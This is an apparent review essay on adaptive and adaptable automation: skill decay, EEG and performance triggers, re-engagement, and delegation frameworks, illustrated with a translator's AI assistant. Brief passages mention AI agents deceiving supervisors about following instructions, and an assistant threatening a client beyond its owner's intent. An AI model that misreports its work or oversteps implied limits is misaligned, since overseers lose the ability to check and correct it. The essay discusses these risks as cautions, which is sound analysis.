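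Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who let it write everything finished fastest and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves were nearly as fast as those four and scored 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result scored 86%. These groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

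The quiz came minutes after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not predict what people can do months later. Programmers with AI may also never need to know the details of a library like Trio, but someone has to recognise faulty code as long as the assistant makes mistakes. According to Engineer's Codex, the assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window. People can hand over far more to today's coding agents, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that these agents make programmers more productive but harm their understanding.

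The pattern also appears outside programming. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) cites a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved practice results by 48%, but the students scored 17% lower when they later sat an exam without it. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), working programmers report a similar but slower effect. They say that when they use AI they read less documentation, and that they learn fewer new languages or learn them more superficially.

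The translator wrote to clients for years before she had an assistant, so in that respect she is like the Polish doctors. If she takes on her first publishing contract this year and the assistant handles the royalties, she will be like the programmers. A colleague who starts out with an assistant at 22 would be like the programmers in almost everything except translating.

### Whether control over the level protects skill

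Under adaptable automation, people can take a task back whenever they like, so they could keep in practice. Few studies have tested whether they do. A 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on adaptive and adaptable automation found almost no data on how well people retain their skills.

The closest thing to a test is a 2016 study of long breaks from practice by Alain Chavaillaz, David Wastell and Jürgen Sauer. They had 28 people run a simulated industrial process for two and a half hours and let them set the level of automated support. The support was right 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. When the same people ran the process again eight months later, their performance, workload and trust in the system had held steady.

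This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that being in control protected anyone's skill. Everyone in the study had adaptable automation, and people with a fixed or adaptive system might have done just as well. The support was also still there when they returned, so the study shows that people can pick up a system again after eight months away, roughly as the translator might after a long leave, but not whether they could manage without it after eight months of letting it do the work.

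Casner's study gives a more worrying hint that people who can switch off automation may not practise the skills that fade. Many airlines let their pilots switch it off for practice, and 11 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot. That gave them practice at steering, which hardly fades. None of them practised navigating without the computer, a skill that does fade.

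People may practise mainly what they enjoy or take pride in. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present. She saw this as a sign of how much their skill meant to them. The translator may well keep writing to her favourite clients herself because she enjoys it. She is much less likely to go back to doing her own tax return, which would earn her no admiration.

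### How much practice is enough

Research on retention offers only a rough guide to how often people need to practise. The question is old, particularly in the armed forces, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) cites a 1948 experiment on it. The 1971 pilots had lost much of their grasp of procedures after four months, but the study tested only that interval, so we don't know when the loss began. US rules let pilots go six months without practice before they lose the right to fly on instruments, two months longer than the gap after which the 1971 pilots did badly. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and in diagnosing faults, but don't say how frequent. Bainbridge suggested a short period of practice in every shift, but had no measurements to support it.

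The kind of practice matters too. Pilots who said they had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in training did no better with the faulty instruments than those who had not. Casner and colleagues think airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Sending a routine invoice by hand every month would probably do little to prepare the translator for a client who disputes the bill.

People would not need a schedule for practicing their skills if they noticed those skills getting worse. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of the developers surveyed name skill degradation as a problem. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) say they learn less deeply with AI, and one sometimes suspects that they would not be doing as well without it. But neither study tested the developers' skills, so those who worry about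 decline may not be the ones experiencing it.

People can certainly misjudge their own ability. After their eight months away, the people in the lay-off study felt less able to manage the system, although they performed as well as before. It would be more dangerous to feel as capable as ever while getting worse. An assistant makes that mistake easy, because people usually discover their weaknesses by getting things wrong. The four programmers who delegated everything ran into few errors or none, so until the quiz they had little reason to suspect how much they had failed to learn.

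## How adaptive systems decide to shift control

People often fail to notice that they are losing track of a task, or losing the skill to do it, so they may leave it with the machine for too long. An adaptive system is supposed to look for signs of trouble and change the level of automation without being asked.

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) describes the process as a loop. Sensors and data feeds supply information about the person, the task, the machine and the surroundings. Software uses this information to estimate, for example, how busy the person is, and the system changes the level of automation if the estimate crosses a threshold. The system then measures again, and the new readings partly reflect the change it just made.

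A thermostat works similarly, but people are harder to regulate than room temperature. When an autopilot takes over the steering, the pilot may relax, turn to another job or start worrying about what the autopilot is doing, and each response would lead to a different next reading of the pilot's state. Designers also have to decide when to undo a change. Feigh and colleagues point out that researchers have said less about this than about when to make a change, although autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have caused accidents.

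### What sets off a change

Researchers usually distinguish five families of trigger: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, models of the operator, and hybrids that combine these.

An adaptive system can shift control when a critical event occurs, meaning something that could endanger the goals of the job. De Greef and Arciszewski's *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* gives the example, on a warship, of a hostile missile coming within a certain distance before the crew has acted against it. Event triggers need no sensors on the person and fit easily into existing procedures. But designers have to foresee the events, and most such triggers ignore how the person is coping, so an engine fire would set off the same help for a calm crew as for an overwhelmed one.

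Performance triggers do respond to the person, but only after the work has begun to suffer, and they require a standard for judging that work. In laboratories, researchers often add a second task, such as watching a dial, and treat a falling score on it as a sign that the main task has become too demanding. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this unworkable in a real command centre. In combat flying, it may be impossible to define good work in advance. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) observe in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* that an odd manoeuvre could be a mistake or a clever response to a surprise.

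The naval system avoids some of these problems by having the computer assess every ship and aircraft on the radar, including those an officer is handling. The computer can then compare its assessments with the officer's without an artificial second task. A growing number of disagreements may mean the officer is falling behind, though it could also mean the computer is wrong.

Physiological triggers use signals from the brain, heart or eyes, which are available continuously, even while someone is thinking hard without pressing any buttons. De Greef and Arciszewski give two reasons not to rely on these signals alone. The body reacts only after the workload has risen, so the signals come late. They can also indicate strain when people are still working well by making an extra effort.

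How a system responds to a signal can matter as much as which signal it uses. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared heart-rate and performance triggers, each with complete and partial transfer of the task. The heart-rate trigger with partial transfer led to about 114% more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. Since the heart-rate trigger did no worse than the others when the whole task was transferred, the signal alone probably does not explain the extra errors.

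Models of the operator estimate workload from the situation, or infer what people are trying to do from their actions. The naval system estimates how much information the officer has to process from the number of radar contacts, and how complicated the situation is from their type. It can therefore act before anyone makes a mistake. However, a model of a typical officer may be wrong about one who slept badly. The system also has to work out what the person is doing without constantly prompting them. Feigh and colleagues mention a program for roof designers that infers the current task from the objects they pick from its menus, but in most jobs people's actions reveal their task less clearly.

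Hybrids combine several of these sources to make up for the weaknesses of each. For example, how to interpret a fast heartbeat depends on whether performance is steady or falling. De Greef and Arciszewski combine performance with a model of workload, and add critical events as a separate safety net. They distinguish an officer who is overloaded and needs the machine to take over part of the work from one who has overlooked a single contact and needs help only with that. The same distinction would help the translator's assistant, which could deal with one missed deadline without taking over her calendar.

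### A trigger based on brain waves

One physiological trigger has a simple enough formula to work through by hand. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome introduced it in 1995, and Bailey and colleagues later used it to compare brain-triggered with manual switching. It relies on an electroencephalogram, or EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Software separates the signal into frequency bands, including theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). Beta activity tends to be stronger when people are alert, and alpha and theta when they are relaxed or drowsy. The engagement index combines the three:

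engagement index = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is that band's share of the signal's total power. The index usually lies between 2 and 20, and higher values indicate more engagement. The software recalculates it every 2 seconds from the most recent 20 seconds of data, then compares the result with the person's own baseline. Bailey and colleagues used the average from a 20-minute practice session as the baseline.

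The system uses this comparison to decide who does a tracking task, in which the person uses a joystick to keep a moving circle on a target. If the index falls below the baseline, the person may be losing focus, so the system returns tracking to them. If the index rises above the baseline, the system takes over the tracking. This is negative feedback, so each switch should push the index back towards the baseline.

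Suppose someone's baseline is 8, and alpha and theta together make up 60% of the signal. When beta is 18%, the index is 20 × 18 / 60 = 6, so the person has to track by hand. Then something catches their attention and beta jumps to 30%. The new data alone would give an index of 10, but the system averages over a 20-second window. After 10 seconds, half the window is still old data, so beta averages 24% and the index is exactly 8, not yet above the baseline. At the next update, 12 seconds after the jump, the index reaches 8.4 and the system takes over. The long window keeps a stray signal from flipping the task back and forth, but it also causes a delay that would matter a great deal in an emergency.

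Bailey and colleagues cite three earlier experiments in which people tracked more accurately with this kind of system. It is less clear that the index measures engagement. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) review earlier EEG research and report that theta rises and alpha falls as a task gets harder. Both bands are in the denominator of the engagement index, so these changes have opposite effects on it. If theta rose more than alpha fell and beta stayed the same, an overloaded person would look disengaged, and the system would give them more to do.

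Aricò and colleagues built a system that measures workload instead. They tested it on 12 students who were finishing a three-year course in air traffic control, and calibrated it for each student with short easy and hard exercises. When a student's workload rose above a threshold, the radar screen hid aircraft that did not concern the student's sector, showed only critical alarms and highlighted the aircraft that was calling. The system made these changes mostly during the hard part of the simulation, and they reduced the students' workload. The students still made all the decisions, and when their workload was low, the system just withheld its help.

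### Relieving people and re-engaging them

The air traffic system relieves people who have too much to do. A system can also use the engagement index to give idle people something to do so that they stay involved. William Rouse argued for adaptive automation mostly as a way to relieve people, while re-engagement is a response to the out-of-the-loop problem. A system can do both by keeping workload between two limits, giving people help when it exceeds the upper limit and more manual work when it falls below the lower one.

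Deciding when to shift control is difficult because the same behaviour can call for more automation or less. If the translator takes three days to answer a message from her assistant, she may be overloaded, in which case it should do more for her, or she may have stopped paying attention to her affairs, in which case it should perhaps do less.

Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, tested both responses to the same signal. They had 31 people steer a simulated car, which kept a constant speed, along an empty road with gentle bends for about six minutes at a time. Six times during each drive, the drivers heard a beep and had to change a CD, which required looking at their hands. An eye tracker registered when they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds.

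In the "backup" condition, drivers steered, and automatic steering switched on when they looked away from the road. In the "forced" condition, the car steered itself, and the automation switched off when the driver looked away. In both conditions, the original steering mode returned once the driver had looked at the road for about 4.5 seconds. In the manual condition, drivers steered throughout.

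| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with automatic steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre (median driver) | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre (median driver) | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating out of 100 (median driver) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced condition had the best average because the automation steered perfectly for most of the drive. When drivers had to steer, though, they strayed further from the centre than in either of the other conditions, and their largest errors were well above those in the backup condition. Cabrall and colleagues compare this to the lumberjack effect. The equipment contributed to the problem, because the steering wheel did not turn while the automation was steering and could be off-centre when drivers regained control.

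Some carmakers do something close to taking automation away from distracted drivers. Cadillac's Super Cruise tracks the driver's head and prompts inattentive drivers to watch the road or take back control. The threat of losing the automation is supposed to keep their eyes on the road. This experiment could hardly test whether it does, because the drivers had to look away and earned points for changing the CD quickly. Even so, they seemed to look away slightly more in the forced condition than when they steered throughout, the opposite of the intended effect. They looked away most in the backup condition, so relieving them of steering also encouraged inattention. This did no harm here because the automation never failed and there was no other traffic.

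Re-engagement seems more promising when people have time to spare. In one experiment, 24 pilots flew an hour-long simulation in which steering was difficult for the first and last 20 minutes and easy in between. One group got help with holding altitude during the difficult phases and took over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes during the easy one. A second group got the help and extra work at the opposite times, and a third got neither. The first group did better on every task and reported less workload. They also detected more failures of the engine automation, even after the task was automated again. The second group did no better than the third.

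This suggests that badly timed adaptation can be useless. But the difficult phases lasted twice as long as the easy one, so the first group also had twice as much help with steering as the second, which may explain some of its advantage. The researchers had also planned the flight, so they knew when it would be hard, whereas a real system would have to detect this during the flight.

### Ten minutes by hand

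*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports that people watch a machine better after doing its job for a while. In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system looked after the engines. They had to notice when that system failed, and all groups did this poorly during the first 40 minutes.

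In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group did the engine task manually for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. The task stayed automated throughout for the control groups. After the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than the control groups.

Parasuraman and colleagues call the first group's method "model-based" because it relies on predicting when people's attention will have faded. But nothing these participants did during the flight affected when they took over, so a clock could have triggered the switch. The experiment is good evidence for handing the task back, but weaker evidence that a system needs to measure who needs it. It also left at most 40 minutes to see whether the benefit lasted. The control groups had no comparable interruption, so some of the improvement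 might have come from the break in routine rather than from doing that particular task.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (Farrell and Lewandowsky, 2000) offers an explanation using a simulated network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. The model reproduces several known findings: people become complacent, the effect depends on how much the automation's reliability varies and how complex the task is, and monitoring recovers after a spell of manual control. Complacency in such a network can be a form of learning. Each time the machine handles a fault and the person does nothing, the link between seeing a fault and acting on it would weaken. Doing the task by hand would strengthen it again.

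If the model is right, the benefit of a spell of manual control should wear off as the person goes back to watching, so one spell would not be enough. But the model fits results that researchers already had, and other explanations might fit them equally well. For example, people could monitor better after manual control because they have a fresh picture of what the engines are doing.

The translator could try something similar by writing to all her clients herself one morning and checking whether she catches more mistakes in the assistant's letters that afternoon. Almost any letters would work if writing them helps her relearn the habit of acting on errors, but if she mainly needs to know what is going on, she would have to write to the clients whose affairs are currently active.

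### Whether the measurement matters

In a series of US Air Force experiments reported in Ruff and Calhoun's (2013) *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, participants supervised several simulated drones while doing other jobs, such as analysing images. The system tracked their performance on five kinds of task and adjusted how much help it gave them with the images. Participants did better on the images and on other tasks than with a fixed level of help, and they preferred the adaptive version.

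The system raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the automation's help improved performance at the high level, which made the threshold for lowering the level harder to meet. People were also most likely to become complacent at the high level. A later version made the criteria for lowering the level easier to meet than those for raising it, which helped keep people at lower levels.

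An AI assistant's own help could also distort its measurements. If the assistant sent the translator's invoices for her, how promptly they went out would be a poor measure of how much help she needed. To find out how well she can manage without it, the assistant would have to look at work she does alone.

The next experiment tested whether the measurements made a difference. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) divided 24 people into two groups. The level of help with the images depended on performance for one group and changed on a timer for the other, about as often as it had in an earlier performance-based experiment. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, although the performance-based system made significantly more changes.

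So the earlier benefits may have come from change itself, which could have kept people alert, rather than from its timing. This would fit the scheduled group's results in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment. But a comparison between two groups of about a dozen people could easily miss a moderate advantage, and the groups also experienced different numbers of changes. Ruff and colleagues recommend a follow-up with yoked controls, who are participants who get exactly the same schedule of changes as someone else but have no influence on it. Any remaining difference must then come from the link between the changes and the person's own state.

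A timer is a serious alternative to more elaborate triggers because it is cheap, private and predictable. However, it cannot help in an emergency, and Feigh and colleagues note that researchers see limited uses for time as the only trigger. A timer seems better suited to re-engaging people than to relieving them, because people lose practice gradually and nobody has to detect exactly when they need more.

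### Rapid switching, surprise and confusion

An adaptive system can end up repeatedly passing control back and forth. Suppose a pilot's workload rises above the threshold and the automation takes over the steering. The aircraft quickly becomes stable, so the system gives the steering back, but the effort of regaining control pushes the pilot's workload over the threshold again. Scallen and colleagues thought this oscillation might become uncontrollable, or distract pilots so much that they would switch the system off.

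Researchers tested fast switching on six experienced pilots, who steered a simulator, managed fuel and monitored instruments. Steering alternated between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds on a fixed schedule. The pilots steered most accurately with the 15-second cycle, contrary to what the researchers expected. They also reported more effort and time pressure with that cycle, although these differences fell just short of statistical significance.

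Short cycles may have helped because they ended each manual spell before errors accumulated, not because they made takeovers easier. In the first 15 seconds after taking over, the pilots steered about equally accurately whatever the cycle length. The extra errors built up later, during the longer manual spells. Three of the five pilots who answered the closing questionnaire said they could not steer at their best immediately after taking over from the automation. The pilots also seemed to manage the fuel worse in those first seconds when the steering was difficult.

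Without limits on switching, control can shift back and forth very quickly. In the brain-triggered system that Bailey and colleagues used, the automation kept the tracking task for an average of 10 seconds at a time. Scallen and colleagues propose a minimum time between switches. Designers can also make it harder to leave a state than to enter it. In the driving study, 1.5 seconds of looking away from the road triggered a change, but reversing it took about 4.5 seconds of looking at the road.

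Even infrequent changes can bother people who don't understand them. Crystal Miller's (2013) *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* compared two versions of a drone-control system. One gave all tasks equal weight when measuring the operator's performance, and the other gave more weight to important tasks. Overall performance did not differ significantly, but people using the weighted version were less surprised by what the automation did and tended to think its changes matched their actual performance. An operator who has put aside a trivial task to deal with an urgent one would hardly expect the system to react as if the work were going badly.

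People can also be wrong about what the automation is doing. Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments in which operators assigned jobs to drones and then planned the drones' routes. Operators performed better on several tasks when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun think people lose track of mixed settings and act on false assumptions about them, and that frequent fine adjustments could cancel out the benefits of automation. The levels in these experiments did not change by themselves, so a system that adjusts each task's level separately might well cause more confusion.

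If the translator's assistant adjusted its twelve settings one by one, she might think it was still waiting for her to approve a fee it had already accepted. A pilot would usually notice such a mistake within seconds, because the aircraft would do something unexpected, but the translator might not find out until the client sent the contract.

### Predicting a slow return

Most triggers respond to what is happening now, and some respond only after performance has declined. Griffiths and colleagues (2022), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, looked for earlier warning signs. Their participants managed simulated air traffic with software that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. When the software occasionally missed a conflict, participants had to spot it and step in. At intervals, they rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation,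 so the researchers could compare each person's ratings with that person's average.

Workload did not predict how well people took over, although many adaptive systems are based on it. People whose trust in the automation was generally average or high responded more slowly to the next failure when they trusted it more than usual. Unexpectedly, people who were generally less tired than others responded faster when they felt more tired than usual. The researchers suggest that future systems could detect when people are vulnerable and act before the automation fails.

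A system of this kind would need to measure trust without constantly asking about it. Participants in an experiment will fill in ratings every few minutes, but the translator would soon stop answering. Her assistant could instead record how long she looks at each letter before approving it. If she used to take two minutes and now takes two seconds, her trust has probably gone up, although she may just be in a hurry.

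Griffiths and colleagues' results suggest that rising trust is a reason to involve her more, for example by asking her to write the next few letters herself. But a developer might instead treat a run of quick approvals as permission to stop asking her. The measurement would be the same in both cases, so whether the system involved her more or stopped asking her would depend on the developer's aim.

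## How people use automation they can adjust

With adaptable automation, only the translator can change her assistant's level, so the developer doesn't have to decide what a run of quick approvals means. But this keeps her in charge only if she uses the control, and most people in experiments have used such controls sparingly.

### Delegation in three dimensions

The leading account of adaptable automation treats it as delegation, in which a person directs a machine much as a manager directs a subordinate. Christopher Miller, who developed the idea with Raja Parasuraman, explains it with a business trip in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005). A boss who says only "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves more to an employee than one who asks for a Monday flight, preferably non-stop, names the booking site, and adds a car and a hotel.

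Miller calls this first dimension abstraction. The second is authority. The employee may hand over a finished itinerary with tickets, or may have to ask the boss about each decision. The third, aggregation, is about resources. One employee can spend $5,000 of the company's credit, while another has to ask about anything over $100. An increase in any of the three counts as more automation.

Sheridan and Verplank's ladder covers only authority. A translator who approves every plan before her assistant acts stays on the same rung, but she can still hand over more and more decisions if the plans get broader. For example, she might approve a single letter in January and a whole month's correspondence by June.

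Miller reduces the ladder's ten levels of authority to seven grades. The last column applies them to a client who has not paid the translator's bill.

| Grade | What the subordinate may do | The unpaid bill |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting | The assistant sends a reminder and the translator hears nothing about it |
| Inform | Decide and act, but report it | It sends the reminder and tells her afterwards |
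| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in | It will send the reminder at noon unless she objects |
| Approval | Plan, but act only after a yes | It drafts the reminder and waits |
| Recommend | Suggest, while the supervisor decides what to do and who does it | It suggests a reminder, and she may prefer to phone |
| Monitor | Comment on the supervisor's own work | She writes the reminder and it points out a wrong date |
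| None | Nothing | She deals with the bill alone |

Software can have a different grade of authority over each part of a task. When a drone photographs a target, its software might need approval to take off, have full authority over the flight, and only recommend how to take the picture. The grade can also depend on the resource, so a unit's software might use the unit's own drone freely but have to ask for the battalion's.

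Organisations can also cap a machine's authority over a certain kind of act. Miller's example is the military rule that a human must always approve the release of weapons, which limits the machine to the approval grade for that act on any mission. A similar rule for the translator might be that the assistant asks before any payment over €200. The rule would still apply if her instructions became broader, so it would guard against some of the drift that a task-by-task setting misses.

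Miller calls all this adaptive automation, but it is adaptable in the sense used here, since the operator makes the changes.

### Calling a play

Miller and colleagues built the idea into Playbook, a planning system for uncrewed vehicles. The name comes from a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. A coach can call a complicated move with a word or two because the players already know what it involves and can work out the details themselves.

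Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a Playbook prototype for planning combat missions. The operator first picks a type of mission, such as "airfield denial", which means stopping an enemy from using an airfield. The software has a description of what such a mission normally involves: flying in, attacking, flying out and perhaps suppressing air defences. The operator must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then press "Finish Plan" to have the software choose the aircraft and routes. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

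An operator who wants more control can specify any part of the plan in more detail. For the flight to the target, the operator might choose a tight or dispersed formation, then pick the aircraft, then set their waypoints. The operator can stop at any level of detail and leave the rest to the software. If the instructions can't work, for example because the aircraft don't have enough fuel to reach the target, the software reports the problem.

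So the depth can change from one mission to the next. The translator could tell her assistant to "deal with the museum's invoice", or she could dictate the amount, the due date and the wording. She doesn't have to make either instruction her default for invoices.

Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate. A supervisor can give a goal, give a plan, rule certain things out, require certain things, or set a policy. The prototype handled plans and requirements, and Miller thought it would need only modest changes to handle goals and prohibitions. A policy is a set of priorities for unforeseen situations. In a separate system for battlefield communications, commanders stated in advance which uses of the network mattered most, and the software divided the scarce capacity accordingly.

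The translator sets a policy when she tells her assistant to favour long-standing clients even if they pay less. The assistant could apply that one sentence to dozens of offers she never sees. Of the five methods, setting a policy probably saves her the most effort and gives her the least idea of what will happen.

### The case for letting the person decide

People who divide up the work themselves should know what they have handed over. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, argues that an instruction also gives the supervisor a standard for judging the result. If the machine does something else, the supervisor can ask whether it never received the instruction, interpreted it differently or could not carry it out. When an adaptive system changes the level of automation on its own, the person may have no expectation to compare the result with.

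Clear expectations also make supervision less tiring. Miller gives the example of an anaesthetist who reviews several subordinates' plans at the start and then gets periodic updates. The subordinates interrupt only when something departs significantly from the plan. An assistant could work the same way, leaving the translator alone while the invoices go out as agreed and interrupting her when a client disputes one.

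This is a good argument that delegation makes a machine more predictable, but a weaker one that it keeps people in the loop. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, the students who lined up targets in advance had planned the work themselves, yet they still recovered slowly when the automation failed.

The benefit probably also fades with time. An operator who planned a mission this morning can remember the plan, but the translator's standing instructions may be ten months old, and she may know no more about them than if the developer had written them.

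Instructions are never complete either. Miller points out that a football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot their opponents, because everyone on the field already assumes this. He calls such shared rules and priorities a "backplane". Delegation is efficient because the supervisor can leave them unsaid, but it goes wrong when the subordinate's assumptions differ. If the translator tells her assistant to get her overdue invoices paid, it might threaten her oldest client with legal action. That would follow her instruction, but she would have forbidden the threat if she had thought of it.

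Miller thought machines had one advantage over human subordinates: none had yet tried to deceive a supervisor about whether it was following instructions. People who delegate to AI agents can't take such honesty for granted. If an agent's reports are unreliable, the translator can't compare what it did with what she asked for, and much of the case for delegation depends on that comparison.

### The work of delegating

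Deciding what to delegate and when takes work. Calling a play takes moments, giving detailed instructions takes longer, and reviewing or negotiating a plan takes longer still. Miller expects the slower methods to give the supervisor a better understanding of what the subordinate will do. A busy person is therefore most likely to skip the methods that would keep them best informed. Handing over more authority also saves the supervisor more work, which gives a busy person another reason to delegate broadly and ask few questions.

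The supervisor also has to know what the machine can do, notice when the current arrangement no longer suits the situation, and remember which arrangement is in effect. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (2025), 16 people drove on a public highway in a car that offered manual driving and two levels of simulated automation. Drivers made errors when switching between modes, but the sample was too small to show how common such errors are.

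These burdens are worst in an emergency, when Rouse expected people to be too busy to ask for help. Researchers have tried to measure them in experiments that compare adaptable with adaptive automation. The translator, by contrast, could review her settings on any quiet afternoon, but she has no reason to do it today rather than later, so she may never do it.

### Most people settle on one level

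*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments in which 154 people ran a computer simulation of a complex workplace. They could choose between up to six levels of automation. About 95% had a clear favourite, which they used more than half the time. They strongly preferred intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale. Most people rarely changed level, and their changes were usually small.

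In one experiment, 40 people trained for three hours on a simulated industrial process, with automation that was right either always or half the time. They then took a test lasting two and a half hours, in which the automation was right either always or 60% of the time. Most people chose a level of automation that relieved them of most tasks but left them the authority to decide. Favourite levels varied a lot between people, and most seldom switched.

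This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that people will hand over everything as soon as they can. Lehman (2019) even found the opposite bias. Participants tended to keep control when the automation was highly reliable, although they sometimes ran out of time as a result.

But people with the authority to decide may not use it carefully. In the experiment with 40 people, those with highly reliable automation became complacent, even though they had all set the level themselves. Training with automation that was wrong half the time also had little effect on how complacent people were later. The translator, too, may want the final say and still not read what she approves.

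The experiments also lasted only hours, so they can't show whether someone who prefers a middle level of automation on the first day will still prefer it after a year in which the automation has almost always been right. Participants had nothing else to do during that time, whereas the translator loses time for paid work whenever she stops to decide about printer ink.

### Whether people choose the level that suits them

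People prefer different levels of automation, and adaptable automation can give each person the level they prefer. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, asked whether that is also the level they need. From 303 students who filled in a questionnaire on attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and shift between tasks, they picked 18 with low scores and 18 with high scores.

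The students had to distinguish lines that appeared briefly on a screen from lines that stayed slightly longer, and short tones from longer ones. They could do this alone or with software that was right 90% of the time. With the software, they could answer first and then reconsider after seeing its answer, or let it answer and veto that answer within three seconds. They could also use one arrangement for the left side and another for the right.

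Students with low attentional control tended to use more automation, spending about 44% of their time letting the software answer first, compared with 29% for the other group. However, the overall test for a difference between the groups' choices was not statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive. The task had a clearer effect. Students let the software answer first more often when they had to handle lines and tones together than when they had only one.

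Hardly anyone used the split arrangement, although it was the middle option on the scale. Thropp and colleagues think working out a strategy for it took too much effort. People who prefer "intermediate" automation may therefore want a particular division of labour, such as making the decision themselves, rather than just any midpoint between full automation and none.

In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues assigned 32 other students either to answer first or to let the software answer first. These students generally distinguished targets from non-targets better than those in the first experiment. Thropp and colleagues conclude that people performed better with a fixed level of automation, and that the control people want may differ from what they need.

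The comparison doesn't support such a firm conclusion. The two experiments were separate and had different participants, so the researchers did not randomly assign who got a choice. The first experiment's averages also combine answers students gave before and after seeing the software's answer, while the second's include only answers given with the software's help. This difference alone would make the students with a fixed level look better.

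The second experiment also supports the point about wants and needs. On the researchers' measure of accuracy, where higher is better, students averaged 2.27 when the software answered first and 1.77 when they answered first. Software that correctly classifies about 90% of both targets and non-targets would score about 2.56. The students wanted to correct the software, but they would have scored higher on average if they had never vetoed it.

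But accuracy during normal operation is a narrow definition of need. The experiment didn't test how students would cope if the software stopped working, or what they could still do unaided after months of accepting its answers.

### Choosing how much to see

People can also adjust how much a system explains. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) thought that people who asked for an explanation might study it more carefully than people who got one without asking. Students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission in a long series. Software recommended a vehicle for each mission and was right 80% of the time.

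With the low setting, students saw how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. With the high setting, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. A student could then spot a mistake by noticing that a condition was missing from the display. Each student worked with the low setting, with the high setting, and with a choice between the two for each mission.

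In the first experiment, 73 students chose the high setting on 39% of missions. In the second, 88 students chose it on 43%. The high setting added no waiting time and little clutter. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never chose it.

Students were no better at telling good advice from bad when they could choose the setting than with either fixed setting. Having the choice increased their reported workload in the first experiment, but not in the second, which measured workload after every mission. In the second experiment, students also trusted the software more when they could choose than with the low setting, but this is hardly an advantage when one recommendation in five is wrong and their judgement was no better.

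The choice may have had little room to improve accuracy, because even the fixed high setting did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either experiment. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined these results with their four earlier experiments, the high setting did help, mostly because people accepted more of the correct advice. It did not help them reject more of the wrong advice. The participants were also students who were still improving at the task when the experiment ended, so experts might choose better.

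In the first experiment, students tended to choose the high automation setting for missions they expected to be harder. They rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a setting, and the missions for which they chose the high setting averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. They chose it about equally often whether a mistake would cost them a little of their bonus or a lot. The whole bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars, so larger stakes might matter more.

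If the translator behaves similarly, she will ask her assistant to explain a confusing royalty clause but not a transfer of €4,000 to a new account number, because the transfer looks easy. A mistake in the transfer would hurt her far more. A fixed rule that the assistant must explain all large payments would apply even if she didn't notice the danger.

### The starting level

If people seldom change the level, and then only by a step or so, the starting level could matter a great deal. Suppose an assistant has six levels and someone else chooses where each user starts. A user who starts at level 5 and moves down a step ends up at 4, while one who starts at level 2 and moves up a step ends up at 3. Both have full control over the setting, but each stays in the half of the scale where they were placed. Whoever picks the starting level would then hold much of the invocation authority in practice,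 even though only the user can change the level afterward. This is an inference from how rarely people switch, not a measured effect of the starting level.

A more favourable explanation for rare switching may be that people try a few levels, find one they like and have no reason to leave it. In the experiment with 40 people, favourites differed widely, which fits this explanation, since a common starting point would tend to leave people at similar levels. But those people had trained for three hours in a laboratory where using the system was their only job. The translator may have set up her assistant in five minutes between two deadlines, so she is more likely to have stayed at the level she started with.

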